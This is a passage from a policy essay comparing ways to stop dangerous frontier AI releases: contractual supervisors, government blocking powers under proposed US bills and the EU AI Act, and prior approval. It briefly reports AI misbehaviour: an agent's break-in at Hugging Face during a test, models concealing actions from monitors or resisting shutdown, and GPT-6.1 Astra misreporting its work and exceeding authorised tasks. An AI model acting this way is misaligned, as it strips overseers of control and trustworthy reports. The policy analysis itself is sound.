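California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. The bill covered audits required by other state laws, so those laws would have determined what an auditor examined, how often, and how the audit affected a release. The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315 as a transparency bill like the laws in California and New York. Anthropic backed all three, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient and wants compulsory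 third-party testing, with a government agency that can block a model.

### A contract with a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using contracts to give embedded evaluators the power they lack, which companies could do before any law required it. The evaluator would become a supervisor with the same access, independent funding, and authority to halt a short, published list of actions. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

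Their proposal lists three things the supervisor could stop a company from doing: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The third responds to the July break-in at Hugging Face. A company could undermine the arrangement by setting the thresholds so high that no stop ever applied, and the proposal identifies this as one way a half-hearted version would fail.

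Before a concern led to a full stop, the supervisor would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. One identifiable person would have the power to order the stop. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The company would also publish who holds each power and who can override it.

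All the participating companies would contribute to a pooled fund administered by the independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. The proposed term sheet for that body limits each contributor to 20% of its funding, so it would need at least five contributors. The body would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, and no company or investment fund it judges would have a seat.

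Under the proposal, each company would also publish two durations for every new generation of models. One runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. Neither figure measures safety, since a long review can still be poor. To limit "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last, each company would publish a rule on which checks it must finish before the next major step.

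The Hugging Face case shows why they care about timing. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If insiders needed two months, an outsider with six days before a launch could easily miss something similar.

The stop and the completion rule have different defaults. The stop is an option arrangement, because the company may go ahead unless the supervisor acts. But if the contract makes the completion rule binding, an unfinished review holds up the release until someone overrides the rule. Under the proposal, the company could not set the reviewers' deadline, so slow reviewers could then block a launch without objecting to it. A developer should know which default applies before it signs the contract.

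The independent body's role is also unsettled. In the main proposal, it is the last step on the escalation path, decides what counts as a completed review, and is the only body that can extend an emergency stop. In the term sheet, it reads companies' answers about who controls what and updates its judgements every six months. It does not inspect model weights or certify safety. Members chosen for the term sheet's role could not judge a disputed cybersecurity test in two days. They would need their own technical staff or have to accept the supervisor's assessment.

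### What would make the contract hold

A company would try to avoid a stop that threatened years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that it could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract does not reach, and conclude that lasting oversight needs a law. Until then, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with companies that accept supervision. The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not give their rivals an advantage.

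Proponents cite as a precedent the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. The threat of expulsion presumably worked because a bank needed the other members to do business. An AI developer that left a safety contract would lose nothing comparable unless its backers and suppliers had agreed to stop dealing with it. Google and xAI run large data centres of their own, so a threat from cloud providers would worry them less.

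Careful drafting could make the contract harder to leave. If withdrawal took effect only after a year's notice, a company could not quit the day before a launch. The contract could also require a deposit that the company would forfeit if it released a model during a stop. The deposit would have to exceed the value of a few weeks' lead over a rival, which could be enormous for the largest developers. Courts award money for a broken contract more readily than they order a party to keep it, so the supervisor should not count on a judge to halt a launch at short notice. Lawyers would also have to check competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on conditions for delaying their products.

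If a company publicly promised to obey the supervisor, the FTC might be able to enforce that promise. The Cato Institute notes that nobody has settled which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls under the accord are "robust". It is much easier to establish whether a company released a model during a stop.

Companies would also want limits on the supervisor. Under the proposal, the contract would define what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and provide a fast right of appeal. Members of the supervisor's team would have to wait before taking a job at the company. The supervisor would also record its decisions not to act, and someone would review them, because holders of strong powers are often reluctant to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, but it never used the strongest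 of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Anthropic could test the idea on a small scale by adding one listed stop to its existing terms with METR. It would then learn how often its evaluators wanted to use the stop and how long disputes took to resolve.

### The invented case with and without the power

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case is an embedded team that can publish its findings but cannot stop a release, like METR at Anthropic. On day 24 it reports 8 failures in 100 attempts, above the developer's limit of 5. Because the team works inside the company, it may have spotted the weakness earlier, and a fix might already be under way. Even if no fix is under way, the developer can still release the whole model on day 30.

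The team can publish its objection itself on the same day, so customers would know about the dispute at launch. Attackers would know too, so the team should leave out how it got past the safeguards. An auditor hired under the White House accord could alert the board committee, which might persuade management to wait. If management went ahead anyway, a yearly audit might record months later that the company had exceeded its own limit.

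If the embedded team instead has the contractual power to stop, and the model is above the capability level on the list, the team raises its finding with the named executive on day 24. The contract allows two days for each step, so the finding goes to the board on day 26 and to the independent body on day 28. If nobody has settled the matter by day 30, the supervisor imposes a short emergency stop.

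The contract also sets the terms of a retest: 400 new attempts, a written definition of failure, and a rule that 26 failures or fewer will lift the stop. If the first result was bad luck, the developer will probably pass and release the model a few days late. If the retest produces 32 failures, the independent body extends the stop until the fix has passed the same test. The fix will be ready on day 66 at the earliest.

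The developer might not have to withhold everything in the meantime. If the list defines the capability level by a model's cyber abilities, a version with those abilities switched off could fall below that level, and the developer could release it on day 30. If the list names the model instead, customers would have to wait for the harmless parts as well.

If the team objects, compulsory sign-off would have much the same result as a power to stop the release. The two would differ if the team were still arguing on day 30 about which answers count as failures. Sign-off would delay the release automatically, but whoever held the power to stop it would have to decide to use that power on incomplete evidence.

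If a rival launches on day 28, the developer will be tempted to withdraw from the contract. Without a notice period, it could do so on day 29 and release the model the next day. If the contract required a year's notice and a large deposit, the developer would have to break it openly and forfeit the money to release the model that soon. A company that feared falling behind for good might still do it, and the supervisor would have no means of its own to take the model offline.

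## The view that government should be able to stop a dangerous release

A supervisor whose authority comes from a contract can order a stop, but a company willing to lose its deposit can release the model anyway. A government can enforce its orders through the courts, with fines and sometimes prison. Supporters of a government power to block releases would let most go ahead and have officials intervene when a model appears dangerous enough. They do not necessarily want officials to approve every model.

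### Why Amodei wants more than transparency

Amodei made this case in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but much less clear how to test for such risks or reduce them. A law written that early could have burdened companies with pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. He said Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety policy, where a rigid list of requirements could take up most of the compliance effort and still omit some of the biggest risks.

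Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported the company's claim that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants compulsory testing by a qualified third party, and he wants government to have the power to block or reverse a release if the model presents unacceptable risks.

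His evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers he wants the law to cover. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. His earlier worry about legislating too soon still applies to these other dangers to some extent. But if a government waits for equally clear evidence about biological weapons, that evidence may come from an attack.

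### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web expects the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

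These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator to assess the risks. To discourage companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

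Anthropic is less definite about the power to block, and offers lawmakers several options. A government agency would review the companies' documents and the evaluators' reports, looking for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
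- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could let it act only on dangers identified by the evaluator or the developer, and require it to ask a court to impose any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the law could allow a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers would get expedited court review. Anthropic does not define how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a "significant risk", or how much evidence the agency would need.

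Anthropic's plan is an option arrangement because the agency would have no deadline and the developer could go ahead with a release if the agency did nothing.

It would also be slower than the essay suggests. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which could be months old. The developer would publish the system card only when it deployed the new model, so the agency might first see the test results on launch day. The agency could stop a launch if the developer had not corrected an earlier violation, but a company with a clean record could release a dangerous model before anyone had grounds to object. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator Amodei takes as his model, must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by requiring developers to send the agency an independent evaluation of each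 new model a few weeks before launch.

Anthropic's proposal partly covers internal deployment. The risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, so the agency would know about them. But Anthropic does not specify whether a ban on deployment would stop the company's own staff from using a model.

### What the European Union can already do

The European Union has had a power of this kind since August 2026. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the same figure that Anthropic chose. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

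If the Commission is worried about a model, it can begin by requesting documents. Its AI Office can then evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine, which it can contest before the EU's Court of Justice.

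The Commission learns about new models partly through the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, with their reasons for releasing it, by the time they put the model on the European market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days after launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

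The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also choose whether to use its power, and its series of requests and evaluations suits a model already on sale better than one due out next week.

### Two bills in Congress

American officials could act faster under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does. The power would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's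 threshold.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary would have to make a written finding explaining the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

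The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed private evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), an evaluator that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral, and the developer could launch the model in the meantime, so this is again an option arrangement.

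The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, works more like a power of recall. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a serious incident "has occurred". Such an incident could be a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with an instruction to shut down, even if it caused no deaths or damage. But the Secretary could not use this power to stop a launch merely because tests had gone badly.

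*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower. It might not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to third parties, whereas the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

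A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the shutdown would stay in force. A release, by contrast, could go ahead if the Secretary did not respond. Keeping the shutdown in force is sensible if the danger is real, but a mistaken shutdown would be costly for the company.

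| Law or proposal | Can officials act before release? | Does the power reach purely internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, if the developer has not corrected an earlier violation | Unclear | Rises with global revenue; no figure given |
| EU AI Act | Mainly after release | No; the power concerns access to the market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
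| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | $20 million a day for defying an order |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July 2026. In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the other bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version of that bill, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

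Any bill that fails to pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the new Congress may be more receptive. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety legislation, but thinks that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

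### A temporary power with safeguards

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants the government to be able to restrict models, but is mainly worried about how a president might abuse that power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argued that the administration had taken control of frontier releases in the summer of 2026 without published rules or clear authority from Congress. Under such a system, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested.

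The Center accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. It wants Congress to consider creating a clear, temporary power to do so. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever law officials relied on, and would also cover models with published weights.

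The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this. The Secretary would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish redacted versions of the final ones. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported a provisional order. But unless the developer made a constitutional claim, no court could review the order until it became final. A mistaken or malicious order could therefore delay a launch for 45 days, a large part of the usual gap between major models, without ordinary court review.

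The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed it. This is a valuable protection, but an administration might get around it by citing another ground, such as foreign policy. The Center's wider rule would make that harder.

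The FRONTIER Act has no congressional override, and one would be difficult to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president for signature. An override would therefore need the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a president who wanted the restriction would presumably veto the override. A better rule would end every restriction after a fixed period unless Congress passed a law to extend it. Orders under the FRONTIER Act do expire after a fixed period, but the Secretary can renew them without Congress.

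### Whether officials would act in time

Critics can object that officials will rarely use such a power, and so will not use it in time when they need it. Credit Suisse's regulator, for example, held back for years. Blocking a launch causes an immediate and visible loss to a company and its customers, while the harm it prevents may never be visible. The evidence may also be a few days old and disputed.

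The FRONTIER Act would help by letting the Secretary act before completing a technical assessment, and by allowing restrictions on one ability or one group of users, which are easier to justify than a ban on a whole model. The evaluator would also have a reason to report problems, because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. The bill would protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits, so the licence is the main thing they could lose.

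This is a good answer for extreme cases. It is weaker for a model that is probably safe but has a small chance of causing a disaster, because an evaluator may hesitate to call that risk "imminent". Hesitation is even more harmful if the developer publishes the model's weights, because no order can recall them.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. This suggests that American officials can act quickly when they want to, though it doesn't show that they judge well which models to restrict. To guard against neglect, Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce to record, before each launch by one of the largest developers, whether officials had considered an order and why they had not issued one. This would not delay any release, but officials would have to explain their inaction if something went wrong.

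### Whether silence would count as approval

A power to block releases may also make people too confident in the models that officials don't block. A developer could tell customers that the government had looked at its model and raised no objection, and a court might be more lenient towards the developer after an accident. This can happen even without a formal review. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" (quoted by the Center for American Progress).

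Under the FRONTIER Act, the lack of an order would be very weak evidence that a model is safe. The Secretary might not have examined the model, or might have found a serious risk that was not imminent. A model that could help someone cause $500 million of property damage would fall below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

The law can deal with much of this problem directly. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law. US securities law offers a precedent for the marketing problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission can issue a stop order against a company's registration documents, but the Securities Act of 1933 makes it illegal to claim that the absence of such an order means the Commission has approved the security. Congress could copy this rule for AI almost word for word. Some customers would still assume that the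 government had approved any model it did not block, but it would be illegal for a developer to tell them so.

### The invented case with a government power to block

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case holds a licence under the FRONTIER Act. Its finding on day 24 that the model exceeded the developer's own limit would not be enough for an emergency order. If the eight answers that got past the safeguards would help only with minor attacks, the Secretary would have no grounds to intervene, and the developer could release the whole model on day 30.

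Now suppose that two of the answers would help an attacker shut down a regional power grid, and the evaluator considers the risk imminent. The evaluator must tell the Secretary by day 27. The Secretary gives the developer two days to respond, and on day 29 issues a provisional order that keeps the disputed cyber abilities from the general public. The developer can still release the model without those abilities on day 30, and can offer them to a small group of security professionals if the order allows it.

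The provisional order would lapse on day 74 at the latest. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 29, the Secretary would have to decide by day 59, and the order would end within seven days of the decision, so by day 66, when the fix is due. If the fix was late, the Secretary could keep the restriction in place by issuing a final order before the provisional order ended, and the developer could challenge the final order in court. If the fix was ready and met the conditions in the order, the Secretary would have to lift the restriction.

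Officials would probably act later under the other laws. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency might first see the new model's results on day 30, and would then have to persuade a judge unless the case was urgent. The European Commission might not receive the developer's full report until three weeks after the launch, and would still have to investigate. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not act until an incident had occurred, by which time the grid might already be down.

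## The view that every release needs government approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless an official finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of prior approval would reverse this default, so that a developer could not release a model until it had convinced a regulator that the model was safe enough. The United States already applies such a rule to aircraft makers and drug companies.

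### Why the developer should have to prove its case

*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving frontier models in much the same way as aircraft, starts with a drug disaster. In 1937 an American drug company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a chemical found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

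Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused it within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress made companies wait for the FDA's approval.

The drug company had chosen its own tests and left out the one that mattered. Giving officials the power to block a product does little to prevent this, because they need evidence against the product, and a company that tests lightly produces little of it. If release requires approval, missing evidence counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to test thoroughly and early. The developer can also produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else, because it has the model, the training records and the people who built it.

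Supporters also argue that requiring approval is fairer. If a model helps someone shut down a power grid, most of the people harmed will never have used it or shared in the profits. A developer may risk its own money, but it has no obvious right to decide alone that strangers should bear a risk of irreversible harm. This argument is strongest for models with published weights.

The case for requiring government approval before every release depends on how severe the harm could be and whether a weaker rule would be enough. Risk to strangers does not justify the requirement on its own, because cars and kitchen knives also put strangers at risk, and by that standard almost everything would need approval.

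### What Third Way proposes

Sexton (2026) argues for this view in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. He wants an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before launch to determine whether it is safe to release. If the model fails, the developer could not release it to the public. He objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone, in government or at a private evaluator, to make that judgment.

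Sexton would accept either CAISI or a licensed private auditor as the reviewer. CAISI could consult classified information more easily, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be further from politics, but they might approve models without proper scrutiny because the developers pay them. Either way, he wants CAISI's budget to rise from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. He also wants models released in tiers, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first.

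The memo does not specify what happens if the review is late. A compulsory evaluation "prior to a new frontier model's launch" implies that the developer must wait, which would make this a veto arrangement. But Sexton also writes that decisions to block or release a model must be "time-bound and reversible", and that he does not want the government to have a "standing veto". "Time-bound" could mean that the reviewer has a deadline or that a refusal expires, but neither reading settles whether a developer may launch if the reviewer misses a deadline.

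That is a serious gap, because Sexton himself warns that agencies such as the FDA can take years while AI companies release models every few months.

### From licensing proposals to the bills in Congress

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which a developer would keep only while it met safety standards. They also considered a licence to develop such a model, because someone could steal it before its release and developers often use models internally first. But they thought only the highest-risk activities warranted licensing, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff.

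Some politicians and executives supported licensing. *Certified Safe* records that Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing requirements based on risk assessments before deployment. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint does not go that far. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework in 2023 that would require developers to hold licences, with conditions such as testing models before deployment and reporting incidents.

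Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its system outside the company, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But the department would only report the risks to the developer, which could then release the system even if the results were terrible. The bill also does not specify whether the developer must wait for the tests to finish. The department would recommend licensing requirements to Congress in a plan due within 360 days, so licensing would come later, if at all.

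The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. By March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, had joined as a cosponsor (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Like the House bills, their bill will have to be reintroduced in January if it does not pass before then.

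Newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve qualifying models, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, which is not yet a bill, would require approval for high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

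The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, resolves the question that Third Way leaves open. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore resembles prior approval, except that the government has a limited time to intervene and a release can proceed without its approval once that time runs out.

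### China's filing system

China already requires something close to prior approval. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes 2023 measures covering public generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through its local offices. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says these requirements apply to companies that build, fine-tune or independently deploy a model. A company whose app directly uses an already filed model only has to register the app.

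The 2024 requirements in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* oblige providers to assess their own services and submit the report with the filing. A national standard based on those requirements took effect in November 2025. A guide from Tech Jack Solutions says providers need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. They also need at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

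Most of these risks concern content. The 31 items fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), notes that some of its guidelines cover how to answer questions about China's political system and history. The general provisions tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but the assessment is in a separate chapter, so a provider could apparently complete its filing without measuring how well its model can break into a computer network.

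It is hard to establish how long a filing takes. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina counted 988 by the end of June. Chinese authorities therefore completed nearly 50 a month, but that rate does not measure how long each company waited. According to Tech Jack Solutions, companies also consult their provincial office informally before they apply, so the full delay would be longer than the formal stage.

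An unanswered application seems to have the same effect as a refusal, because a live service must display its filing or registration number. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) also warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may take down public services that have not completed the filing. The published totals leave out companies that officials rejected or that gave up.

China's system is evidence that a state can approve hundreds of AI services a year without stopping companies from launching them. But Chinese officials can decide which answers about politics are acceptable and then write questions to test for them. An American regulator worried about catastrophe would have to predict what a model might do in the hands of a skilled attacker, or when nobody was watching it.

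### Conditions for approval to work

*Certified Safe* takes the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as examples of successful approval regulation. From 2010 until the paper appeared in 2024, American commercial aviation had only two deaths. That count excludes the 346 people killed in 2018 and 2019 when two FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX planes flown by foreign airlines crashed. *Certified Safe* also identifies conditions that help such a system work, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

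Approval is easier when products go through clear stages, because the regulator knows when to check them. Frontier models broadly fit this pattern, since developers design, train, test and release them in roughly that order. But developers also use a model internally before release and keep changing it afterwards, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval.

The regulator also needs a manageable number of applications. If five large developers each release a major model about every 110 days, the regulator would receive about 17 applications a year. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Carvao, although approval would need more thorough work. The threshold for requiring approval may be harder to maintain. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which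 had 280 billion. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on computing power will miss some dangerous models unless it is lowered, which would bring in more models.

Government approval is most useful where companies know much more than the public and society can tolerate very little risk. Frontier AI meets both conditions, at least for dangers that could kill many people.

The regulator must also be able to list what a safe product has to do and test each item. Frontier AI meets this condition least well. *Certified Safe* cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's analysis of an "FDA for AI" on how hard it is to write a complete list when the risks are new. The FAA can require a test of how much load an aircraft part will bear. A regulator can test how often a model's safeguards against cyberattacks fail, but not yet whether people will keep control of the model. Nat Purser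 of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

Finally, the regulator must be able to catch cheating. A developer might report false results, leave out the required safeguards or release a different model from the one that officials approved. Customers and researchers may notice if a company switched its public model, but they would not see it secretly using an unapproved one internally.

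### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that there is no agreed safety test. Without one, a regulator can't prove a model either safe or dangerous, so it could refuse every model or approve them all, depending on how willing it is to block a release. Supporters can reply that this is a poor reason to let the developer decide, since the developer has no reliable test either. They can also propose a narrower approval, in which the regulator approves a model's safeguards against specified cyber and biological misuse, for specified users and a limited time, without certifying that the model is safe in general.

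The narrower version seems workable now, but it would do less than the original proposal promised. It would not have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose main faults were misreporting its work and going beyond its authorised tasks. The regulator could add tests for these faults as researchers develop them, but until then other rules would have to cover them.

Requiring approval can also protect established companies. They can spread the cost over more customers and keep selling an approved model while a newcomer waits. They also employ many of the people who know how to write the tests, so a regulator without its own experts may come to depend on those companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, and waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. A high threshold for requiring approval would exempt most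 start-ups. A wealthy newcomer would still have to wait, but if the regulator treats applicants equally, a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested.

Models released abroad are harder to control. American officials cannot stop a foreign company from publishing weights, and an attacker can download them from anywhere. A second bill from Gottheimer would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reports, but criminals could still get them. American officials also could not rely on China's filing system, which covers services for the public in China and mostly tests content.

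Supporters can reply that if the most dangerous abilities appear first in American models, delaying those models still gives defenders time to fix security flaws. This argument holds while American developers are ahead. If foreign developers publish equally capable weights, requiring American approval would delay useful products and do much less to stop attacks. The Sanders-Casar bill calls for international agreements, which would help if other countries accepted and enforced them.

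### The invented case under prior approval

Suppose the developer in the invented case applies for approval on day 0, and the evaluator works for the regulator. The developer can dispute the evaluator's finding on day 24, but the full model stays off the market until the developer shows that the failure rate is within the limit of 5 in 100.

This burden of proof makes a retest much harder to pass. Under the hypothetical contract with an embedded supervisor, 26 failures in 400 new attempts were few enough to lift the stop. A regulator that wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5% would allow at most 12. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would pass the contract's test about 15% of the time and would almost never pass the regulator's. But a model with a true rate of 3%, well within the limit, would still fail the regulator's test about 40% of the time.

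The developer fails the retest and finishes its fix on day 66. If the regulator then needs ten days to check the fix, the full release comes on day 76, 46 days late. The regulator could approve a version without the disputed cyber abilities on day 30 and let selected security professionals use the complete model in the meantime.

Suppose the regulator has not finished its review by day 30. Under a strict approval rule, the developer cannot release even the harmless parts and does not know how long it will have to wait. Under the American AI Security Act, if the NSA got access on day 0 and extended its review, the review period would end on day 60. If the NSA still had not finished, the developer could release the whole model that day, six days before the fix was ready.

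The rival planning to launch on day 28 would need approval too, so the developer would have less reason to cut corners. But if the rival is abroad and publishes its model's weights, American customers could download them while the developer waits for approval.

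## How vetoes and options affect errors and delay

When a reviewer has not finished by the planned release date, a veto will sometimes delay a safe model, while an option will sometimes allow an unsafe one to be released. Which is better depends on how often each mistake happens and how serious it is.

### Screening in series and in parallel

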